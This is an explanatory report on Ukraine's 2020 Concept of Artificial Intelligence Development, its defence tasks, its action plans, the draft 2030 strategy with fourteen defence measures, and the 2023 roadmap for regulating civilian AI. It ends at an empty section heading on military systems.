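# Ukraine's 2020 Concept of Artificial Intelligence Development and its defence priorities

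## What the 2020 Concept says and what it asks for in defence

The Concept of Artificial Intelligence Development in Ukraine (the Concept) is a policy document that sets the country's priorities for artificial intelligence (AI) up to 2030. The Ministry of Digital Transformation, which is responsible for Ukraine's AI policy, drafted it, and the Cabinet of Ministers approved it on 2 December 2020 by order No. 1556-r. It covers nine areas of public policy, including education, justice and defence. Russia began its full-scale invasion less than fifteen months after the approval, and both armies have since used AI in the fighting. In 2026 the ministry proposed repealing the Concept and replacing it with a new strategy.

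A Cabinet order (*rozporiadzhennia*) is an instruction from the government to state bodies. It is not a law, and Parliament does not vote on it. The OECD's *Concept for the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an entry in its database of national AI policies, lists the 2020 Concept as a binding regulation. That label fits ministries better than companies, because the order contains no penalties and creates no regulator.

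Concepts of this kind normally need a second document, an action plan with measures and deadlines. In January 2018 the Cabinet approved a concept for the digital economy, *Про схвалення Концепції розвитку цифрової економіки та суспільства України на 2018-2020 роки* (2018), and its action plan in one order. It also told ministries to report on progress every quarter. In 2020 the Cabinet approved the AI Concept before its action plan. According to Ukrinform's *Ukraine approves artificial intelligence development plan until 2030*, it gave the Ministry of Digital Transformation three months to draft the plan.

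### A large AI industry beside a state arms industry

Mykhailo Fedorov, then minister of digital transformation, told the Cabinet meeting that Ukraine had "almost 150 suppliers" with enough experience in AI, more than any other country in Eastern Europe. The National Repository of Academic Texts, a state archive, had published the comparison behind this claim in October 2020, in *Концепція розвитку сфери штучного інтелекту в Україні* (2020). Poland came next with 110 companies, and Belarus had 45. Ukraine's total had quadrupled in three years.

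Other counts give very different totals. Hennadii Androshchuk's book on AI and intellectual property, *Штучний інтелект і інтелектуальна власність* (2022), reprints the explanatory note to a draft patent law. The note cites a survey that found 57 AI companies in Ukraine, which placed it in the region's top three, and a LinkedIn figure of more than 2,000 institutions and software companies. The industry was large for Eastern Europe by any of these counts, but the figure of "almost 150" depends on what qualifies as an AI company.

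The state was much further behind, ranking 57th in the 2020 Government AI Readiness Index, which measures how prepared governments are to use AI in public services. The ministry forecast that the Concept would lift the country by 10 to 20 places, to 37th at best.

Ukraine's arms industry had little in common with the technology companies. It consisted mainly of state-owned enterprises, many of them within the state concern Ukroboronprom, and only a handful of private manufacturers won state defence orders. A few state institutes did much of the AI development for the sector. The industry concentrated on conventional hardware, had a reputation for corruption, and used AI only sporadically. This was still the case in 2020, although the country had been at war since 2014, when Russia seized Crimea and fighting began in the east. *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine*, by the Washington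 think tank CSIS, traces Ukrainian military AI from 2014.

### How the ministry made the text, and who doubted it

In 2020 the ministry set up an expert advisory committee on AI, with members from the industry, and produced a draft of the Concept by May. The ministry went through it with 100 industry specialists before the repository announced the public discussion on 22 May, in *Обговорення Концепції розвитку сфери штучного інтелекту в Україні* (2020). The announcement lists the draft's themes: training developers, AI businesses, use of AI in government and the main industries, privacy, and lastly cybersecurity and defence.

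The ministry's reasons were largely commercial. UkrINTEI's *Join the discussion on the Concept for the development of artificial intelligence*, an English version of the call, begins by saying that advanced countries had invested hundreds of billions of dollars in AI over ten years. It then says that using AI in products, services and defence was becoming a key to success in international markets.

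By October the draft had been through public discussion, and the other ministries concerned had agreed to it. Rubryka's *Government approves Concept for Development of Artificial Intelligence by 2030* (2020) reports that the Cabinet approved the text on 2 December on condition that it be revised, but does not specify the changes.

Many people in the technology sector were wary of a state plan. Their industry had grown without significant public support, and many believed it had grown partly because the government left it alone. In *Ukraine's roadmap to an artificial intelligence future*, Vitaliy Goncharuk (2021) described "considerable skepticism" when the plans appeared, but little sign of a backlash once the Cabinet had approved them. He attributed this to the people who worked on the document, who were practitioners from private companies, many of them members of an informal professional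 group since 2013. Goncharuk headed the expert committee, so this is a supporter's account of the sceptics, but he acknowledged their doubts and wrote that "the jury is still out" on whether the plan would work.

The government's case for a plan was uneven. The explanatory note sent to the Cabinet with the draft, which Rubryka quotes, said the lack of AI legislation kept Ukrainian scientists and companies from playing an active part in the world market. This is hard to reconcile with the ministry's own figures. The number of companies had quadrupled without such legislation, and Google, Samsung and Rakuten had opened AI research centres in the country.

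Goncharuk had better arguments. Ukraine's technology sector earned its money mainly by writing software for foreign clients and needed to move into more valuable work. It also needed a better education system to supply graduates. On defence, Goncharuk pointed out that Ukraine was among the world's twelve largest arms exporters. Goncharuk cited a forecast that virtually all weapons systems would contain some AI by 2030, so a country that fell behind would lose its buyers. The war in the east created a more urgent need for technology that could save lives at the front.

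The order's opening list of problems also supports the case for state action, because private companies could not have fixed most of them alone. The list includes weak mathematics among school leavers, a lack of research grants and poor-quality government data.

### The definition of AI and the principles

This account follows the text of the Concept reprinted in Androshchuk's book. The order defines AI as "an organised set of information technologies" that makes it possible to perform complex tasks using scientific research methods and algorithms. The algorithms process information that the system has received or has itself produced while running. The definition also covers creating and using the system's own knowledge bases, decision-making models and algorithms, and choosing how to achieve its assigned tasks.

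This broad definition does not mention machine learning, the technique behind most current AI, or grade systems by how independently they act. It can cover both a program that sorts maps and one that selects targets, and nothing later in the order treats them differently.

Ukraine had signed up to the OECD's recommendation on AI in October 2019, and the Concept presents its own principles as fully consistent with the OECD's. There are six:

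- AI should contribute to inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.
- Developers and users must respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, and provide safeguards.
- Systems must comply with data protection law and the constitutional right to private and family life.
- Information about AI systems should be open, and organisations should disclose it responsibly.
- Systems must work reliably and safely throughout their life, with continuous assessment of risks.
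- The organisations and people who develop, deploy or use a system answer for its proper functioning.

The order makes no exception for the armed forces, so military systems formally have to meet the same conditions as civilian ones, including openness. The Concept does not explain how a secret weapons project could meet the openness requirement.

### The nine priority areas

The order gives government bodies work to do in nine areas. The main points in each are as follows:

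- Education and professional training: train teachers to work with data and AI, open specialised degree programmes, and offer stipends to adults who retrain.
- Science: bring in grant funding, refund part of researchers' costs for leading international conferences, and support work with foreign research centres.
- Economy: improve AI companies' access to investment and computing power, place state orders for AI systems, and plan the retraining of people whose jobs automation could replace within five to ten years.
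- Cybersecurity: protect the systems on which the state and critical infrastructure depend, using software that classifies threats and selects a response automatically, and reduce government bodies' reliance on foreign security software.
- Information security: monitor social networks and online media, and counter attempts to manipulate the public with false or one-sided information.
- Defence: use AI in seven kinds of military system.
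- Public administration: automate decisions on some public services, forecast epidemics, and search officials' decisions for signs of misconduct.
- Legal regulation and ethics: bring OECD and Council of Europe standards into Ukrainian law, and write an ethical code for AI.
- Justice: offer the public automated legal advice, use data to plan the rehabilitation of convicted people, and decide minor court cases on the basis of an AI analysis if both sides agree.

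The areas overlap. For example, work on military computer networks could come under cybersecurity or defence, and the public administration tasks include better analysis of international defence trends for use in foreign and domestic policy.

The order also has a separate list of general directions, such as winning a significant share of the world AI market. Another is that Ukraine should introduce AI in defence, education, the economy, public administration and cybersecurity to ensure long-term competitiveness on the international market. The ministry had used the same commercial reasoning in its call for discussion.

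### The defence tasks

The short defence passage requires the use of AI in seven kinds of system. It describes most of them in a few words, so the examples below are illustrations and do not come from the order.

Command and control, the systems commanders use to gather information, make decisions and direct their forces, is first on the list. AI could combine reports from many units into a single picture of the battlefield, or compare possible plans. The order does not specify whether the software may only advise on decisions or may also make them.

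The Concept next lists weapons and military equipment, without further detail. The phrase could cover a gun sight that recognises vehicles, software that predicts when an engine will fail, and a drone that navigates by camera when its satellite signal is jammed.

An English paraphrase of the Concept, published during the full-scale war, adds "unmanned systems and unmanned demining solutions" at this point. Androshchuk's reprint of the order includes neither phrase, though the item covers drones because they are military equipment. The December 2020 wording may have differed from the reprint in places, because Androshchuk's book appeared in 2022–23 and the ministry's 2026 proposal refers to amendments to the order and its action plans.

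The Concept also lists the collection and analysis of information during combat. A unit receives video, radio reports and sensor readings faster than people can go through them. Software can pick out the few that matter, such as video of a vehicle moving behind a tree line, while there is still time to respond.

The order lists intelligence analysis as a separate task, together with support for reconnaissance and map data processing. Much of this work happens away from the fighting and over a longer period. An analyst might have software compare two satellite images of the same area to find new trenches, or use it to update maps as bridges and roads disappear.

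The Concept is unusually specific about cyber threats. It calls for systems that detect attacks quickly, scan for malicious code in advance, or look for suspicious patterns of behaviour "rather than specific code". Traditional antivirus software looks for specific code by comparing files with a library of known malicious programs, so it can miss a new one. A behavioural system learns what normal activity on a network looks like and raises an alarm when something departs from it, for instance when a clerk's account starts copying thousands of files at night. In the Ukrainian sentence, the words "based on AI" could describe either the defences or the threats, but the examples that follow suggest the defences.

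The next item is simulation and "cognitive modelling" of the combat situation. In a simulation, staff officers run a battle many times on a computer, varying decisions or chance events, to see which outcomes recur. The order does not define cognitive modelling, but in systems analysis the term usually means a diagram of causes and effects, with arrows showing how strongly one factor influences another. A planner could change one factor, such as ammunition supply, and trace the effects through the diagram.

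The list ends with "cognitive analysis" of the capabilities of military units. The English paraphrase omits this item and gives only six tasks. In defence planning, a capability is the ability to carry out a given task under given conditions. It depends on people, training, equipment and supplies together, so a brigade with all its vehicles but only half its crews may not be able to attack.

The sentence after the list helps explain why the list is so short. It states that defence planning documents define the priorities and main tasks for military AI, but the Concept does not name those documents. In effect, the Cabinet included defence on the national list and left military planners to decide the content.

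The defence passage sets no targets, and no deadlines apart from the Concept's general horizon of 2030. It doesn't assign its tasks to particular bodies or provide money for them. Some of this is also true of the civilian areas, but several of those name something officials have to produce, such as the ethical code or the plan for retraining workers. The order's list of expected results has entries for specialists, research, business, cybersecurity, harmful information, public services and regulation, but none for defence.

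The order does not mention autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. It neither bans nor permits them, and it does not require a person to approve an attack. Its opening list of problems includes defence among the fields where legal regulation of AI is missing or inadequate. However, the tasks under legal regulation deal with international standards, legal services and ethics in general, and none of them addresses military use.

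### The rival strategy

After the ministry's 2020 Concept, the Institute of Artificial Intelligence Problems, a state research body under the Ministry of Education and Science and the National Academy of Sciences, wrote its own national AI strategy for 2021-2030, *Національна стратегія розвитку штучного інтелекту в Україні 2021-2030* (2021). The institute meant it for approval by presidential decree, and the title page has blank spaces for the decree's date and number. The president is commander-in-chief under Ukraine's constitution, so a decree would have given the strategy a more direct link to the armed forces than the ministry's Concept had.

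Technology entrepreneurs had advised the ministry, while academics with their own theory of AI wrote the institute's draft. In a passage that Androshchuk quotes, Anatolii Shevchenko, one of the institute's leading scientists, defines AI as an algorithm for solving problems that an "artificial consciousness" has formed. The Concept's definition does not mention consciousness.

The institute's draft used more direct language about defence than the Concept did. Three of the five abbreviations listed at the front of the draft stand for "unmanned aerial vehicle", "Russian Federation" and "decision support system". The Concept mentions neither drones nor Russia, although the war in the east was in its seventh year when the Cabinet approved it.

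The institute kept working on its version. In *Regarding the Draft Strategy Development of Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine (2022–2030)*, Shevchenko, Bilokobylsky and Vakulenko (2022) presented it in English, still as a draft, with the start date postponed by a year. At the end of 2025, the OECD's database still listed the Cabinet's Concept as active.

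## How the Concept was to be carried out, and the strategy drafted to replace it

The budget request for carrying out the Concept in 2021–2023 was UAH 14.39 million, about $500,000 at the December 2020 exchange rate. That might pay for some studies, staff and training courses across the nine policy areas, but not for developing a weapon or building a computing centre. The armed forces have their own budget, so the figure does not show Ukraine's total spending on military AI, but it suggests that the government never meant to fund such work through the Concept.

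### The action plans

The first action plan followed in 2021, and a second covers 2025–2026. The OECD's database summarises the second plan in *Action Plan for the Implementation of the Concept for the Development* (2025), which lists the plan as binding and names the Ministry of Digital Transformation as the responsible body. The plan addresses defence, higher education, cybersecurity, public administration and regulation. Its defence objective is to ensure "the safe use of AI in the defence sector".

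The 2020 Concept required officials to bring AI into seven kinds of military system, while safe use concerns how the forces handle the systems they have. The plan's methods are new regulations, methodological recommendations, international standards and educational programmes, none of which would give a unit a new system. The OECD's summary gives no deadline for the defence work apart from the plan's two-year term and reports no completed defence measure.

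The plan was also meant to fix insufficient coordination and the lack of a comprehensive approach to AI in key sectors. The Concept was supposed to have provided such an approach more than four years earlier.

In spring 2026, the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine looked back at the Concept in the first version of its intended replacement, the *Strategy for the development of Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine*. The ministry credited the Concept with laying the foundation for state AI policy and with significant progress in the population's digital literacy, but named no defence result. Elsewhere in the draft, it called defence the most mature field of practical AI in Ukraine, but it dated the new methods of fighting from 2022 and did not connect them with the action plans. This does not prove that officials left the defence measures undone, since some may be secret, but it gives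 little support to the idea that the plans drove military AI.

### A separate programme for industry

In 2024 the Cabinet approved another concept, by order No. 320-r, which outlines a state research and technology programme for AI in priority industries up to 2026. The OECD's entry, *Concept of the State-Targeted Scientific and Technological Programme* (2025), lists the defence industry among these industries, along with mechanical engineering, chemicals, coal mining, nuclear power, healthcare and agriculture. The Ministry for Strategic Industries, which supervised arms production, shared responsibility with the Ministry of Digital Transformation and the Ministry of Economy.

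The 2020 Concept covers the armed forces' use of AI, while the 2024 document covers the factories that supply them. For example, software that finds cracks in shell casings on a production line would fit the 2024 document but has no obvious place among the 2020 Concept's defence tasks.

The OECD's entry describes the newer document as more targeted and applied. However, it was another concept that needed a further document before much could happen. At the end of 2025, the entry still described it as at an early stage and expected to become a comprehensive programme "in the long term", although the document expires in 2026.

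### The working group's advice of August 2023

Advisers, not ministries, wrote a much more detailed list of military AI tasks under the Concept. In August 2023, a year and a half into the full-scale war, the expert committee's working group on security and defence issued its recommendations, the Expert Advisory Committee on the Development of Artificial Intelligence's *Regarding critical development priorities technologies of artificial intelligence* (2023). The group had fifteen members, with Goncharuk at its head, and cited the 2020 order as its basis. It recommended that public and private money go into seven directions within one to three years:

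- Unmanned systems made in Ukraine: navigation without GPS, coordination between several drones or robots, autonomous performance of tasks, and recognition of enemy weapons.
- Disinformation: tracing false stories and networks of bots to their source, detecting hostile AI-generated material, and giving special law enforcement agencies "deepvoice and deepface" tools.
- Logistics: predicting when equipment will need repair, forecasting supply needs, and using robots to deliver cargo and evacuate people during fighting.
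- Mines and ammunition: finding mined areas from satellite, drone and thermal-sensor data, then managing the clearance and checking its quality.
- Cybersecurity and communications: radio intelligence, electronic warfare, encryption, and protection against fraudsters who use AI-generated voices or video.
- Conditions for developers: simpler imports and licensing, access to battlefield data, and easier testing.
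- Shared infrastructure: automated battle management, war games, face recognition, damage assessment, training data, testing grounds, and Ukrainian-made sensors.

Some of this repeats the Concept, which already covered battle management under command and control, war games under simulation, and disinformation under information security. The group was far more specific about drones, which the Concept covered only as military equipment. Navigation without GPS, for instance, matters because electronic warfare can cut a drone off from satellite signals mid-flight. The 2020 defence tasks did not list logistics or mine clearance separately.

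The biggest addition was a set of demands on behalf of developers. The Concept mostly treats AI as something for the state to introduce, but the working group also wanted the state to remove obstacles it had created. A company that trains software to recognise camouflaged vehicles needs many real images of them, and the armed forces collect such images every day. The group asked for a simpler procedure for passing battlefield data to developers and a legal basis for exchanging data between companies and state bodies. It also wanted Ukrainian and foreign companies to be able to test new products "on the battlefield" with fewer formalities.

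The group wanted autonomous systems that could make decisions and adapt as a mission changed, but it did not discuss whether a person should have to approve an attack. The 2020 Concept does not discuss this either.

The group warned that Russia had announced investments of more than $1 billion in AI over the coming years. It wrote that without similar investment and effective project management, Ukraine would find it very difficult to compete in military AI within two to three years. The Russian figure is about 2,000 times the budget request for the Concept, though the comparison is rough because Russia's announcement covered AI in general, while Ukraine's request was for carrying out one policy document. Even so, reallocating money within the Concept's budget could not have provided the investment the group called for. The group added that the technologies would take at least six months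 to develop, so the state should immediately offer grants or create new bodies to run the work.

The recommendations were advisory. The committee had no power to make a ministry spend money or release data, and it assigned no tasks to particular ministries. Several of the same ideas, including shared military data, training datasets and closer work with private developers, appear in the ministry's 2026 drafts, now with deadlines. The drafts do not credit the committee, and three more years of war could have led officials to the same ideas.

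### Why the ministry drafted a new strategy

Before its second action plan for the 2020 Concept began, the government had already decided to write a new AI policy. On 31 December 2024 the Cabinet approved WINWIN, an innovation strategy up to 2030. According to the explanatory note to the draft AI strategy, WINWIN's plan for 2025–2027 called for a new Cabinet programme document on AI.

In the spring version, the ministry gave a blunter reason, writing that the Concept's provisions "have now been exhausted in terms of their policy instruments and operational objectives". It cited the rapid development of AI, changes in the security situation and the need to bring Ukrainian law into line with international standards.

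That verdict is hard to test for defence, because the ministry did not assess each defence task and the tasks had no targets. Using AI in command and control is also an ongoing task with no clear end point. "Exhausted" makes more sense as a judgement that the Concept no longer gave officials anything useful to do.

Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation dropped the word in the next version of the strategy, *Стратегія розвитку штучного інтелекту в Україні на період до 2030 року* (Strategy for the development of AI in Ukraine up to 2030), which it put out for consultation in June 2026. In that version, the ministry wrote only that new conditions required an updated approach. Both versions keep the Concept's broad definition of AI almost unchanged and add a separate definition of an "AI system" that mentions varying levels of autonomy.

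### Defence as the first stage

The draft 2030 Strategy has three stages. The first uses the security and defence sector as a "catalyst" and prioritises unmanned systems, intelligence from maps and imagery, cyber defence and logistics. The second brings AI into public administration, education, healthcare, energy and agriculture. The third covers exports and integration into European and world markets.

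The 2020 Concept treated defence as one of nine areas, while the draft strategy puts it first. The ministry expects military work to produce practical skills, computing capacity and ways of managing data that civilian bodies in the other areas can later use.

There is a reasonable case for this. The war has given Ukrainian teams experience and data that few other countries have, and in wartime the armed forces have the strongest claim on money and staff. But in the June version, the ministry notes that most Ukrainian AI specialists work in computer vision and related military uses, and that experience with large language models and AI agents is limited. The civilian stage depends heavily on those weaker areas, since the ministry wants an "agentic state" in which AI agents handle much of the routine work of government. Specialists in military computer vision may have a lot to learn before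 they can automate public services. Military data is also harder to share than skills, because much of it is secret.

### The fourteen defence measures

An operational plan for 2026–2028 accompanies the strategy. The June version, the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Операційний план заходів з реалізації у 2026-2028 роках Стратегії розвитку штучного інтелекту* (2026), has fourteen measures under the task of strengthening national security and defence:

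- By September 2026: appoint senior officials for AI in the main security and defence bodies that hold data.
- By December 2026: start a special funding programme for defence AI and review needs every year; set up a "Defence AI Factory" and a defence data coordination centre; staff central units that label data and generate synthetic data; adopt rules for training datasets, with a compulsory security assessment.
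- By December 2027: start a training programme for defence AI specialists; form a working group on ethics and law and train commanders and operators in ethical use; open a secure store of military data; open a closed repository of code and models for approved developers.
- By December 2028: introduce more flexible export controls and licensing; connect the Defence AI Factory with EU and NATO initiatives; put into service one AI system for analysing defence data and another for supporting commanders' decisions.
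- No deadline: train service members to use, control and maintain AI systems.

The Defence AI Factory is a platform for coordinating the state, the armed forces and private companies, not a production plant. It is meant to allow secure data exchange within Ukraine and with other countries. It is separate from the civilian "AI Factory", a computing complex that the same plan schedules for the end of 2028.

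The less eye-catching data measures may matter more. Before a model can learn to find an artillery piece in drone video, people usually have to label the data by marking artillery pieces in many frames. Synthetic data consists of artificial examples, such as computer-made images of the same gun in snow or at dusk, and is useful when real examples are rare or secret. The plan would assign this work to central units with access to restricted information, and the military data store would hold the results for approved users.

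The two command and analysis systems are "multi-agent", meaning that several AI programs share a job. One might search intelligence reports while another checks supply records and a third drafts a summary for the commander. The plan describes the commanders' system as a tool for automated queries and summary analysis. It would therefore inform decisions rather than make them, although a summary that omits an important report could still lead to a bad decision.

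The export measure has the clearest link to 2020, when the ministry argued for AI partly as a route to international markets. The new licensing system is supposed to let companies sell dual-use products, which have both military and civilian uses, to civilian and allied buyers.

The Ministry of Defence is responsible for thirteen of the fourteen measures, usually with other bodies. The state communications security service, the Security Service of Ukraine and the Ministry of Digital Transformation are responsible for the remaining one, a set of rules for datasets. The draft is a clear improvement on the Concept here, because the Concept's defence passage did not assign its tasks to anyone.

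The draft strategy's numerical targets are weaker. The ministry wants 50 defence AI projects under way and 500 specialists trained by 2028, rising to 100 projects and 2,000 specialists by 2030. It also wants the time between confirming an operational need and deploying an AI solution to fall below 12 weeks by 2028 and below 8 by 2030. The draft gives no baseline for any of the three, so readers can't tell from it whether eight weeks would be much faster than now. The deployment target also excludes the time a brigade waits for its need to be confirmed, even if that takes half a year.

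### A funding programme without extra funding

The plan calls for a special funding programme for defence AI by December 2026, but gives no amount. According to the June strategy, the bodies responsible for each measure must pay for it from their own budgets or from other lawful sources. According to the explanatory note, carrying out the order needs no additional budget money and will have no direct or indirect effect on state spending. The note mentions international technical assistance and EU programmes as other possible sources of funding.

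The two positions are compatible if the Ministry of Defence pays for the programme with money it already has, or if foreign partners pay. In the first case, the programme takes money from something else in the defence budget. The measures also include two large software systems and a secure data platform, which are unlikely to be cheap. Neither the strategy nor the note states their cost, although the note refers to attached financial calculations. The 2020 request did state a sum, though a very small one.

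### What changed between spring and June

The spring version of the plan, the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Operational plan of measures for implementation in 2026–2028*, had twelve defence measures and did not name the bodies responsible for each. The June version added two measures, on training service members and on rules for datasets. Outside the defence task, it also requires the Ministry of Defence and other bodies to draw up a list of AI systems that must be able to work offline. Offline operation could matter to any unit whose connection is jammed.

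The strategy's description of defence became shorter and more cautious. In spring the ministry had promised large-scale use of autonomous systems in the air, on land, at sea, in cyberspace and across the electromagnetic spectrum. It also wrote of "deterrence through denial", the idea that an enemy will not attack if it expects to fail. The June text keeps the broad use of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems but drops most of the military theory.

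The June version also drops two expected results from the defence task. One was a specialised AI research institution with internationally recognised experts. The other was a promise to use Ukraine's combat experience in legal, ethical and technical frameworks for AI and autonomous weapons. It keeps the ethics group, the training for commanders and the wish to shape international standards for responsible use, but its list of results no longer mentions autonomous weapons.

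### The proposed repeal and the Concept's legal status

The order that would approve the strategy would also repeal order No. 1556-r, its action plans and all amendments to them. The plan for 2025–2026 would therefore lapse too.

The ministry held a public consultation on the draft from 15 to 30 June 2026. According to its report on the consultation, only the telecom operators' association TELAS sent comments, and none of them concerned the defence measures. The ministry accepted TELAS's proposals on dependence on foreign cloud services and on the powers of a future AI regulator, but rejected a sentence warning that state platforms should not monopolise the market.

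In July the Cabinet was still preparing to approve the strategy, as dev.ua reported in *"AI Factory", 30,000 specialists and 500 times more powerful calculations*. There is no sign that it had done so by early December 2026. If it had not, the Concept and its action plans are still in force and the new plan is already behind schedule. The September deadline for appointing senior AI officials has passed, and four more defence measures, including the funding programme and the Defence AI Factory, are due by the end of December.

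## The Ministry of Digital Transformation and the 2023 roadmap for regulating AI

The Ministry of Digital Transformation forms Ukraine's AI policy but does not command the armed forces. In 2023 it started a separate plan for regulating civilian uses of AI, which has produced more documented results than the Concept's defence passage.

### What the ministry can and cannot do

The ministry's work on AI includes drafting Cabinet orders and bills, publishing guidance and running pilot projects. It cannot pass laws and has limited power over companies. In its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Ukraine* (2024), the ministry acknowledged that without a law it had no authority to demand reports from AI companies.

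The ministry relies on the expert committee for much of its specialist advice. Goncharuk, who headed the committee from 2020 to 2022, wrote in Futurium's *The War in Ukraine and AI Regulation* that the committee stopped making policy when the full-scale war began. Some members went to the front, and others advised the military on technology. By 2023 the committee was making policy again and helped the ministry write the Roadmap.

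In April 2025 a Cabinet resolution extended the ministry's remit to robotics, unmanned systems and semiconductors. The official notice, *Government expands Ministry of Digital powers* (2025), lists new requirements for technology suppliers, financial support for companies that make drones or chips, and a system to test and certify new products. Digital State UA's *Ukraine Advances Toward AI and Chip Policy*, an official English account, adds that the remit includes using these technologies to strengthen defence. NAKO, an anti-corruption watchdog for the defence sector, went further, saying that the ministry will help supply the armed forces with unmanned systems and other military technology, set priorities and draw up state programmes.

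The resolution partly formalised work the ministry was already doing. Komersant Ukrainian's *Another agency to officially work for defense needs in Ukraine* notes that the ministry had initiated Brave1, the government's platform for funding and testing defence technology, which opened in April 2023.

The Ministry of Defence's Directorate of Digital Transformation in the Defense Sector carries out state policy on defence itself, including military technology, information systems for the forces and the defence of military networks. The Ministry of Digital Transformation can, for example, support a company that builds a drone able to recognise vehicles, and can propose a programme to produce more of them. But the Ministry of Defence decides whether to approve the drone for service, and commanders decide how to use it.

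Bill No. 13141 would bring the two ministries closer by making the Ministry of Digital Transformation part of the security and defence sector. Parliament's national security committee recommended passing it at first reading, according to Ukrainian News' *National Security Committee recommends that Rada grant Digital Transformation Ministry defense status*.

### The Roadmap, step by step

The ministry presented the Roadmap on 6 October 2023, in *Artificial intelligence regulation in Ukraine* (2023). The Roadmap was modelled on the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which was then still a draft. The Act bans a few uses of AI, sets strict requirements for high-risk systems such as software that screens job applicants, and requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot.

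The ministry calls its approach "bottom-up", because the lighter measures come first:

1. The state gives companies voluntary tools, including codes of conduct, written guidance and ways to assess a product's risks.
2. Companies and officials spend two to three years preparing. Companies adapt their products, and officials learn to judge AI systems by examining real ones.
3. Ukraine adopts a law modelled on the EU AI Act.

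*Ukraine's AI road map seeks to balance innovation and security*, an official's account of the plan published by the Atlantic Council, describes the first phase as a time for companies to learn to check the ethics of their own systems.

At the launch, Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister, said that military AI helped to track Russian troops, shoot down missiles and guide drones to their targets, and that work on the rules would let Ukraine move faster. But none of the tools announced was for the armed forces.

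### The reasons for a law, and for delaying it

The White Paper, which the ministry published for consultation in June 2024, sets out the reasoning in detail. The ministry ranks the paper's three goals equally: competitive companies, protection of human rights and membership of the European Union.

The business argument is that many Ukrainian companies will have to follow EU rules anyway. The ministry cited a survey of 219 AI companies working in Ukraine, 125 of them headquartered abroad. A company's headquarters do not show where it sells, but EU rules can still affect a developer in Kyiv who writes part of a German firm's product. If that part breaks the rules, the German firm may face a penalty, so it has a reason to choose another supplier. Ukrinform's *Ukraine develops AI regulation roadmap* reports that Fedorov also argued that identical rules would attract investment.

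The ministry's main human rights concern was automated decisions. A system that learns from past hiring records can repeat the prejudices in them, and the same can happen with loans or state aid.

The third goal leaves Ukraine the least choice. At a meeting in April 2024, EU officials told Ukraine and Moldova that they should bring the Act into national law before joining and have a supervisory body working by then. They also said the Council of Europe's convention on AI was an inadequate substitute. They set no deadlines for individual provisions, which gave the ministry room for its gradual approach.

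The ministry had practical reasons to delay a law on AI. It argued that a law would be ineffective without a regulator, because courts act too slowly to stop a harmful system from repeating a violation. A regulator needs money and specialists, and the ministry thought the state was extremely unlikely to have enough of either to spare during the war. It also wanted to see how the first countries to regulate AI fared, following the rule "learn from other people's mistakes, not your own".

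This reasoning makes sense for a country at war, but until a law is in force, a person harmed by an AI system has to rely on older legislation, such as the data protection law. The ministry stressed that companies must still obey it.

### What the ministry has delivered

The ministry's *Regulation* page lists dates for each part of the Roadmap. The results below come mainly from the ministry's own June 2026 summary, reported in dev.ua's *In 2026, the Ministry of Digital Affairs plans to develop a law*.

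| Measure | Planned dates | Position in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Prepare 2023–2025, launch 2025–2026 | 90 applications in a year, 15 products audited |
| Voluntary codes | 2023–2026 | One code, 14 companies |
| HUDERIA | Pilot 2023–2024, adapt 2024–2026 | Workshops held |
| Guidelines | General 2023–2024, sectoral 2024–2026 | 11 sets published |
| Ukrainian AI law | Develop 2023–2026 | Working group has met |

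The sandbox is a scheme for testing new products under state supervision. A company applies with an AI or blockchain product and, if accepted, gets advice on safety, legal compliance and intellectual property before putting it on the market. In the White Paper, the ministry planned to favour products with a medium or high impact on human rights, partly because officials would learn more from them. The audits involved 23 experts, but the figures do not show how many products the companies changed as a result.

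The voluntary code dates from December 2024, according to *Regulation of artificial intelligence* (Kozhukhar and Petrenko, 2026). Its 14 signatories include the writing-software company Grammarly and the ride-hailing service Uklon. They promise transparency, fairness, safety and data protection, and agree to manage risks and report on how they follow the code. They also formed an organisation for the ethical use of AI. The code has no legal penalties, so a company that breaks it mainly risks its reputation.

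HUDERIA is the Council of Europe's method for assessing how an AI system affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. An assessor first studies where and how people will use the system, then consults those it may affect. The assessor then judges how likely and how serious each harm would be and plans how to reduce it. For instance, an assessor might find that a system for ranking housing aid applicants disadvantages displaced people whose records are incomplete. The agency could then have a person check those cases. The Ministry of Digital Transformation's spring 2026 draft plan includes an online version of HUDERIA for developers by December 2027, which would also be voluntary.

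The guidelines cover fields such as the media, education, law and the civil service. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Ukraine* notes that, like the other materials, they are recommendations. Some of the White Paper's ideas have taken longer to carry out. In March 2026, Kozhukhar and Petrenko still described a legal advice platform for developers as a future project.

### The timetable and the draft law

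Under the current timetable, soft measures run from 2024 to 2027 and full alignment with the EU AI Act follows in 2027–2030. The ministry gave the same end dates in *AI regulation* (2025). One passage in the June 2026 version of the draft strategy also places full alignment in 2027–2030, but another continues the soft measures until 2028 and schedules the law and a single digital regulator to begin operating in 2028–2030. Both passages could be right if Parliament passes the law in 2027 and enforcement begins a year later, but the ministry does not explain the difference.

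The official position on the law has become firmer. In June 2025 Fedorov said that Ukraine "definitely won't adopt European acts word for word" and was not rushing, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine will not mirror EU AI rules* (2025). A year later the ministry, by then under acting minister Oleksandr Bornyakov, announced that Ukraine was ready for clear legislative rules and that a working group would develop the law during 2026, according to SUD.UA's *Ukraine Plans to Integrate AI into Government Bodies by 2030* (2026).

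Pressure from the EU probably explains much of the change. In March 2026 the European Commission gave Ukraine its conditions for accession, which include aligning its AI legislation with European standards. In April Ukraine approved a national programme for adapting its laws to EU law, and the programme requires a separate law on AI. SUD.UA's *Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine Will Have Its Own Legal Framework* (2026) reports that the working group, which has more than 100 members, held its first meeting in June.

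The spring draft plan set deadlines of December 2026 for sending the AI bill to the Cabinet and June 2027 for a second bill creating the regulator. Parliament would still have to pass both. Meanwhile, a July 2026 amendment to the EU's AI Act postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

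### Whether the rules cover military systems

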